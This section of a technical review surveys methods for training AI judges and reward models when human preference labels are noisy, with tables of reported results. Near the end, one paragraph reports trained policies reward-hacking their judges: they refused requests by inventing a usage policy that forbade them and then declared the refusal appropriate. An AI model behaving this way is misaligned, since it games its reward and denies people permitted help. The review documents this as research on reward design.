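The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5% at 10% noise lies within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results, and the larger losses come from fixed errors at much higher rates. None of these studies trained a judge. A judge might be more robust, because many preference pairs share features from which it can learn the right rule. But it might be less robust, because each pair has only one wrong verdict, so a wrong label always rewards an answer the judge can easily give.

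### Repairing labels during training

A wrong label on a mathematics problem can mislead a model only if the model sometimes produces that wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label active. If the model never produces that answer, the label is inactive and every rollout earns 0, so the problem wastes computation but the model learns nothing false. For a judge, a wrong label is active at any step where at least one rollout names the worse response. Label errors therefore do the most damage on pairs where the judge is undecided.

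The team noticed that early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on mislabelled problems, because what it learned from correct labels carried over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses this to replace suspect labels:

1. For the first few passes, the model trains on the recorded labels. The system notes the most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that gave it.
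2. The system then checks whether that share has been rising, and whether the current favourite is also the most common favourite over all passes so far.
3. If both conditions hold, the favourite becomes the label. Otherwise, the recorded label stays.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8.

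| Share of wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with refinement | Active: GRPO | Active: with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in all ten settings, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. The gains were uneven (1.7 points with 30% active errors but 6.4 with 50%), so chance probably explains part of the pattern. With 4,000 problems and 50% active errors, refinement raised the score from 37.8 to 41.4. The team also tried label smoothing on the 800 problems with 50% active errors, but the score there barely changed, at 35.1.

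In the 50% active test, the favourites that met both conditions were right more than 90% of the time. A judge's favourites would probably be right less often. A mathematics model can give many different wrong answers, so growing agreement on one answer is evidence that it is correct. A judge has only two verdicts, and reinforcement learning tends to make it more consistent about whichever it favours. If it favoured the wrong verdict on a hard pair, its growing consistency would look the same as if it were right and the label were wrong, and the method would overwrite a correct label.

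Errors that most annotators share are an even bigger problem. Yang and colleagues assume that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, and that correct labels on other problems push the model toward the right answer. Both assumptions may fail if most annotators prefer fluent but irrelevant answers to number-theory questions. The judge would become steadily more confident in the majority's mistake, and refinement would then erase the few labels that contradict it.

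### Finding bad labels in reward-model data

Conventional reward models offer another way to find wrong labels, since a pair's loss is higher when its label disagrees with the model's prediction. But a model that drops its high-loss pairs will keep the ones that agree with its own mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to avoid this by training two reward models together. In every batch, each model selects its lowest-loss pairs for the other to train on. Before each pass, the system also sorts the data from easy pairs to hard ones so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

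Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tested them on RewardBench. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, a standard reward model scored 64.4%, one that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, and the pair method scored 74.4%. Robust versions of the loss did worse than no correction. Sorting the data without filtering it gave 71.5%, so most of the improvement came from the order of the pairs. With no added errors, the method scored 77.6% and the standard model 66.5%. They attribute the gains on the original data to errors that were already there, which is possible, but sorting alone again explains most of the difference.

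A more direct test is whether the pairs with the highest loss had flipped labels. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels under the pair method and 78% under a standard model. Loss is therefore a good detector of random flips, and adding a second model improves detection only a little.

Zhang and colleagues' data also suggest a way to tell mislabelled pairs from hard ones. Some pairs kept a high loss throughout training, as expected when the label is wrong. On others, the loss fluctuated and the model's predictions were close to chance, and people who inspected these pairs found many in which the two responses were hard to tell apart. But the method uses only the size of the loss and treats both groups as noise, so it would remove correct labels on subtle pairs along with careless labels.

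*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which compares each label with those of similar texts. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. SelectiveRM matches labelled examples with the model's predictions, and the penalty for a match is larger when the two texts differ in meaning or when the label and the prediction disagree. The method has to match only a set fraction of the examples, so it leaves out those with the largest penalties. The best fraction is roughly the share of labels that are right, so developers need some idea of the error rate.

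In tests with simulated errors in ratings of single responses, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.083 on HelpSteer and 0.089 on a safety dataset. SelectiveRM reduced these to 0.063 and 0.057, while the best of the other methods reached 0.066 and 0.062. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM can fail when errors follow a systematic pattern that resembles a real preference.

SelectiveRM can fail on hard examples for a related reason. Two worked solutions to 17 × 24 may be almost identical apart from the final number, so a text-similarity measure places them close together. If most solutions that look like this have good ratings, a correct bad rating for the one that ends in 398 looks like an outlier, and SelectiveRM may discard it. Comparing an example with its neighbours identifies unusual labels, including correct ones from the only annotator who checked the arithmetic.

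### When most annotators are wrong

Suppose four of five annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one. The soft reward is 0.8 for the wrong verdict and 0.2 for the right one. The margin weight is 0.6, three times that of a 3–2 vote, so the judge learns this mistake faster than it learns from a pair with a close vote. If the five votes reflect the wider population, a calibrated judge reports an 80% preference for the wrong answer. An abstention reward of 0.6 gives the judge no reason to abstain, since choosing the wrong answer has a higher reward.

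Better analysis of the votes can't correct a wrong majority. Each annotator votes for A with probability 0.8 if A is right and the error rate is 0.2, but also if B is right and the error rate is 0.8. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, however many are collected. The flip model can distinguish the cases only under the assumption that ε is below one half, which amounts to assuming that the majority is right.

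More detailed noise models often also assume that most annotators prefer the better response. Im and Li analyse random mislabelling and a second model in which annotators err more often when the two responses are closer in true quality. If the gap in quality is d, an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(d/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertainty. This describes hard pairs better than a fixed error rate does. But for any positive gap, the probability stays above one half, so a large enough crowd always favours the better response.

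### How often people prefer the worse answer

Several experiments show that style can hide errors. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2024 that crowdworkers perceived fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written response that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three to ten minutes to check an answer. After the model was trained with human feedback, evaluators more often judged its wrong answers to be correct, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. They judged single answers rather than pairs, but the result suggests that errors shared by evaluators become more common as models learn what people approve of.

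These studies show that the problem exists but don't measure how often it affects an ordinary preference dataset. The best indication is Jha's finding that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref pairs where each group agreed internally. If the experts were right every time, about one in eleven of the crowdworkers' unanimous labels on those pairs was wrong. The true share may be lower, because the two groups can also differ in taste, or higher, because both groups may have been wrong on some pairs.

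We can't answer the question from published noise rates either. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a model gives low probability. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit. A high rate can mean that annotators made mistakes, that they disagreed for good reasons, or that the model couldn't predict their choices. The tool also misses errors that most annotators share, because a model trained on their labels learns to predict those errors.

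### What outside information adds

To find a wrong majority, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the same annotators' impressions. For mathematics and code, they can often check the answer. J1 labels its 5,000 mathematics pairs this way, without annotator votes, so an answer's fluency can't affect the labels.

Experts can sometimes check answers that a program can't. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries written by people, and found errors in 372 of them. One author corrected each faulty query and a second verified the correction. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7–12.1% more accurate than models trained on the original version. Applying the algorithmic correction from the work on faulty checkers to the original version gave no consistent improvement. People write these queries instead of voting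 on them, so the error rate can't be used to estimate errors in preference data, but the experiment shows how much real human errors can reduce accuracy and how hard it is to remove their effect by changing the algorithm.

Expert time is expensive, but having experts review only disputed pairs would miss the worst cases, because a wrong majority can be unanimous. By checking a random sample of 300 unanimous pairs, experts could estimate a 10% error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. They would not find the wrong labels in the rest of the data, but they could learn which kinds of pair tend to have them.

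Knowing the error rates for different kinds of pair can be enough to correct a wrong majority. Suppose experts find that annotators choose the longer response on 90% of the pairs where it is better, but also on 60% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, so the error rates are 10% and 60%. Natarajan and colleagues' general formula allows different error rates in the two directions, as long as they add up to less than 1. Under this formula, a verdict that matches the label earns 1.67 more than one that doesn't if the label favours the longer response, and 5 more if it favours the shorter one. When the shorter response is better, choosing it earns 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 more on average than choosing the longer one, so the judge learns the right verdict although most labels are wrong. When the longer response is better, choosing it earns 0.9 × 1.67 − 0.1 × 5 = 1 more on average. GRPO's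 standardization would remove the difference between these two reward gaps, and the judge would again learn the majority's mistake.

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues developed after SelectiveRM, estimates such rates separately for each example. They note that noisy feedback alone generally isn't enough to determine these rates, so they set aside 5% of the training data with trusted labels. A model predicts, for each response, the chance that annotators mark it as bad if it is good and the chance that they mark it as good if it is bad. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels from the recorded ones, and adjusts the rates until similar texts in the noisy and trusted sets have similar labels. It then trains the reward model with Natarajan and colleagues' correction.

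On HelpSteer with simulated errors, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time. CleanRM reached 0.343, compared with 0.286 for SelectiveRM and 0.291 for the best earlier method that also used trusted labels. The same correction reached only 0.100 with a single error rate for the whole dataset, so estimating a rate for each example accounted for nearly half of the improvement over ordinary training. In a test on another dataset, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the trusted labels, or 3% of the training data.

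CleanRM can in principle tell a mislabelled example from a hard one, because the trusted labels show how often annotators go wrong on similar texts. But it relies on that similarity, so a trusted set with no number theory would help it little with errors in number theory. The experiments also don't include real wrong majorities, because Pan and colleagues treated the datasets' original ratings as the truth and flipped some of them to create errors. Any mistake that the original raters shared would have counted as clean in both training and testing. The method scores single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave an extension to preference pairs for later.

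*JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compares two programs and picks the better one after reasoning in writing. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, supply all the training labels. The judge doesn't see the test results, so it has to learn to spot errors by reading the code.

Their trusted set addresses the mismatch between the training data and what the judge will face, rather than label errors. The training problems are older and easier, and weaker models wrote the candidate programs. The trusted set is small and contains newer problems and programs from stronger models. At each step, the judge updates on weighted training data, and the system then adjusts the weights so that this update would have lowered the loss on the trusted set. A pair gains weight if the judge can still learn from it and doing so helps on the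 trusted set.

On 131 recent programming problems with four candidate programs each, choosing at random gave a working program 76.0% of the time. Qin and colleagues' judge reached 84.7%, and a perfect judge would have reached 87.0%. On hard problems, using the second, trusted set to weight the older data raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while training on the trusted set alone lowered it by 2.3 points. The test set is small, so these gaps amount to a few problems, but they suggest that a trusted set too small to train on can be used to weight a larger one.

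The same weighting could separate mislabelled pairs from hard ones, although Qin and colleagues had no wrong labels to test it on. Training on a hard pair with a correct label should improve the judge on trusted pairs, so that pair's weight would rise, while a mislabelled pair should make the judge worse on them and lose weight, even if the judge and most annotators agree with its label. Standardization wouldn't cancel the weights, because they multiply the loss. Outside code and mathematics, though, people would have to label the trusted set. If they share the annotators' mistake, the weighting will favour pairs whose labels contain it.

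## How keeping contested pairs compares with discarding them

All the methods described so far use computation on contested pairs that developers could discard. Discarding them takes little computation, works with a plain binary reward, and has a good statistical argument in its favor.

### The case for filtering

Count a vote for response A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If a share p of annotators prefer A, a single vote has an average of 2p − 1 and a variance of 4p(1 − p). To learn which response the majority prefers, with a given level of confidence, a judge needs a number of votes proportional to

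4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

| Share who prefer A | Average of one vote | Variance | Votes that put the average two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 396 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.96 | 96 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 | about 2 |

Learning which way the majority leans therefore takes about 43 times as many votes at 60% as at 90%. The votes can all come from one pair or from many similar pairs, but in GRPO each pair requires a full group of rollouts however close the vote is. Knowing the majority's preference is also less useful on close pairs. Siding with the majority instead of the minority pleases an extra 20% of people on a 60–40 pair and an extra 80% on a 90–10 pair. A developer with a fixed budget and a good supply of clear pairs therefore has good reason to prefer the clear ones.

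The factor of 43 applies only to a judge that has to pick a side. If the judge should instead report p, the number of votes it needs for a given precision is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The close pair then needs less than three times as many votes as the 90% pair, so the argument for filtering is much weaker.

### What a filter removes and what it leaves in

Filtering also changes which prompts the judge sees. Unclear requests caused about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a judge trained on filtered pairs has to learn to handle such requests mostly from clearer ones.

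A filter also lets through some close pairs whose votes happen to look clear. Suppose developers collect three votes per pair and keep only unanimous ones. A pair that splits raters 60–40 survives 28% of the time, and 77% of the surviving labels favour the majority's choice. A judge that learned to state probabilities from these labels would report 0.77 instead of 0.60. The filter would therefore make the judge overconfident on such pairs, even if its reward is a proper scoring rule.

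Errors that annotators share are more likely to pass the filter. If 80% of annotators make the same mistake on a pair, the pair passes 52% of the time, and 98% of the labels that pass are wrong. Without the filter, the majority of three votes would be wrong on 90% of such pairs.

Developers can collect more votes on a contested pair instead of dropping it. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked people which of two actions by an AI agent handled private information better. They collected at least two votes on each training pair, and more when there was no clear majority. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. When people's tastes split 60–40, five votes identify the majority's choice only 68% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes.

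*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that keeps a preference label if two reward models both agree with it and flips the label if they don't. People who later checked the labels agreed with 86% of the kept ones and 92% of the flipped ones. When a single 8-billion-parameter reward model was the filter, they agreed with 69% and 57%. The check uses human judgment as the standard, so it can't reveal mistakes that people share. When a pair is a matter of taste, either label is defensible, so flipping it doesn't correct a mistake.

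### Direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared keeping, down-weighting and dropping contested pairs when training the same pairwise judge by reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of models.

Wu and colleagues train a model to predict how annotators label sentences. They give contested examples more weight by multiplying each reward by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 for a unanimous example and 1 for an even split. On ChaosNLI, this raised accuracy by about three points over normal weights and reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.192 to 0.181. However, the paper's formulas also standardize the rewards, which cancels the weight except on unanimous examples, where every reward becomes 0 and the model learns nothing. The method therefore amounts to discarding unanimous examples, whereas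 the usual filter discards contested ones. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per example, so probably few are unanimous, and the gain may be largely chance.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested both weighting and dropping in RaRE, a method that trains a policy instead of a judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answers medical or science questions, and two AI judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. RaRE uses the probabilities each judge gives to the five ratings to compute that judge's average rating, then weights it by 1/(1 + variance), so a confident judge counts for more. If the two judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points for medicine), RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, which drops it from the update.

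The table gives scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The untrained model scored 0.257.

| Source of the reward | Without dropping | With dropping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average | not reported | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

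Confidence weights alone did slightly worse than the best single judge, and combining weights with dropping did best. But the benefit of dropping ranged from 0.003 to 0.040. In a test of different thresholds on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of answers dropped, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it by nearly two. Scores probably vary by several points between training runs, which is at least as much as dropping gains. On science questions, where the team trained each version five times, dropping raised the score from 0.372 to 0.412, which was not significantly different from the best single judge's 0.406.

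RaRE's disagreements also differ from a split human vote. In additional runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped answers, so the two judges mostly differed in strictness. One question asked whether a mother's need for bone marrow could override her child's refusal to donate. The criteria required the answer to say no, but it said yes. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and the other judge rated it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini had missed a plain error, and dropping the answer discarded the correct rating along with the wrong one. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could remove answers where only one judge detects a safety problem. RaRE also drops single answers rather than whole prompts, so it changes the mix of prompts much less than a filter on preference pairs does.

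*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared excluding ties with including them when training world models, which are networks that predict what happens next in an environment such as a small game. The models were trained on comparisons of which predicted move is more realistic. A program labeled the comparisons and marked a tie when both predictions were equally far from the truth. Included ties were given a target of one half, as in some conventional reward models.

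| Game | How the team chose comparisons | Error without ties | Error with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Uniformly | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | By uncertainty | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Uniformly | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | By uncertainty | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Uniformly | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | By uncertainty | 0.078 | 0.085 |

The effects are small and vary in direction, and even the largest, in Sokoban, has overlapping confidence intervals. These ties are exact and nobody disagrees about them, so the experiment applies only to pairs of nearly equal responses, not to those contested because of taste or mistaken labels. If judges behave similarly, keeping nearly equal pairs will do little to improve accuracy on clear pairs, and any benefit would have to show up in other measurements.

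### Measuring the difference

A single accuracy figure can hide the effect of keeping contested pairs. Suppose 80% of test pairs are clear and 20% are contested. One judge correctly judges 95% of the clear pairs and 50% of the contested ones, and another correctly judges 93% and 60%. Their overall scores are 86.0% and 86.4%, but their scores on the contested pairs differ by ten points. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that the ranking of AI judges changed on the examples where the judges disagreed.

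Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for each level of agreement or preference strength. *Each Prompt Matters* does this for Shopee's judge, with five categories from "much better" through "about equal" to "much worse", and reports high accuracy in all of them. Each result should be compared with the highest accuracy achievable at that level. If the test labels are single votes, for example, a judge's expected accuracy on pairs where voters split 60–40 is at most 60%.

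Calibration on split pairs shows whether a judge has avoided false certainty. The test should compare the judge's stated probabilities with votes, since majority labels would reward overconfidence. One fresh vote per pair is enough to compare two judges by their Brier scores, because noise in the votes adds the same expected amount to both. Identifying the split pairs takes several votes per pair, but developers shouldn't reuse those votes for scoring. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, five votes will split 3–2 for A about a fifth of the time. A judge that correctly gives A a probability of 0.8 would look overconfident when scored against that 60% share.

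Neither measurement detects whether a judge repeats the annotators' mistakes, because a judge that does so scores well on both. To test for this, developers can collect ordinary human votes on mathematics or coding pairs, check the answers independently, and select the pairs where the majority was wrong. A judge that always agrees with the majority scores 0% on these pairs. Developers also need to measure the judge's accuracy on pairs where the majority was right, since a judge that always disagrees with the majority would score 100% on the pairs it got wrong. If 9% of majorities were wrong, 1,000 checkable pairs would yield about 90 pairs with a wrong majority, enough to estimate the judge's accuracy on them to within about ten percentage points.

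### Benchmarks that leave out close calls

Common benchmarks can't measure most of the effect of keeping contested pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests judges on responses to images and text. For its 1,277 pairs on general correctness and preference, three annotators each chose the first response, the second or a tie. The researchers excluded pairs where all three answers differed or most annotators chose a tie, and labelled the rest by majority vote. They then scored judges on whether they picked the winner.

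Suppose two responses are nearly equal, and each annotator has a 30% chance of choosing either one and a 40% chance of calling a tie. The rule excludes 57% of such pairs. The other 43% stay in the test with a winner that is effectively random, so every judge that picks a winner averages 50% on them. A judge that correctly calls a tie gets no credit on the excluded pairs and is marked wrong on the rest. The rule also counts a 2–1 vote for one response the same as a unanimous vote, so a judge that gives that response a probability of 0.6 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99.

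Excluding close calls makes sense when testing whether judges can recognise clear differences, because that test needs reliable labels. But it biases any comparison between keeping and discarding contested pairs. If training on contested pairs leaves less computation for clear ones, the benchmark measures the resulting loss of accuracy on clear pairs, but not the better calibration or the correct ties.

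### When a judge's probabilities become rewards

When a judge supplies the rewards for training another model, an obvious reward for response A is the probability the judge gives to the letter A. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, tried this while training its Beam model to hold better conversations. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the preference logits saturated, and responses earned nearly the maximum reward for marginal improvements or none at all.

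GRPO makes saturation worse. If six of eight responses get rewards of 0.99 and two get 0.98, standardization gives them the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 produces a full-sized update. Without standardization, the update would almost vanish, even if some responses were much better than others.

Scoring each response separately didn't solve the problem for Reflection AI, because the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. The company instead had the judge compare each response with a fixed reference response and choose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. This worked better than either alternative. The five levels let the judge mark a preference as slight, but the human labels used to calibrate it still leave out some disagreement, because each is the mean of the three most similar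 ratings out of five.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, attribute the saturation to the judge's written reasoning, which usually settles the verdict before the judge writes the final letter. Their alternative does not use the probability. The judge compares each response either with the others in its group or with a set of reference responses, and the reward is proportional to the number of comparisons the response wins.

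The team trained 8-billion-parameter Llama judges on HelpSteer3 and used them to reward a policy of the same size. The table gives the policy's scores on three chat benchmarks when it reasoned before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of the verdict, after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
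| Probability of the verdict, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against reference responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |

Rewards based on counting wins clearly outperformed the reward based on probabilities. Part of the gain may come from extra comparisons, since the probability reward used only one reference response and the win-based rewards improved as the team added references. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also trained their judge only to predict the labelled winner, so the result doesn't show how a judge would perform if it were trained with a proper scoring rule to output a probability such as 0.55 on a close pair.

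When a judge is certain of every verdict, win counts can still rank responses by quality, because a better response beats more of the others, but they can't show how divided people's tastes are. If 55% of people prefer short answers and the judge always picks the short one, a short answer beats every long reference response and earns the maximum reward. Training then pushes the policy toward short answers as strongly as if everyone preferred them.

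A judge's agreement with labels is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward for training policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen judges to match a stronger model's scores from 0 to 9. They then rewarded policies with the judge's expected score, the average of the ten scores weighted by their probabilities. Judges with and without written reasoning matched the stronger model's scores about equally well. But policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards while the stronger model rated them lower. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with the stronger model, but they did so by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

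A fixed set of human votes can't reveal such a strategy if none of the rated responses use it. Reflection AI therefore collected new human labels every two weeks on responses from its latest models. As the model improved, people's main concern shifted from whether a response covered everything to whether it stayed focused. In the final check, human raters preferred Beam to a rival model in 56.3% of comparisons, almost exactly the 56.5% that the company's automated evaluation had predicted. This match is reassuring about the overall ranking, but a judge could produce it and still be wrong about how people split on most individual pairs.
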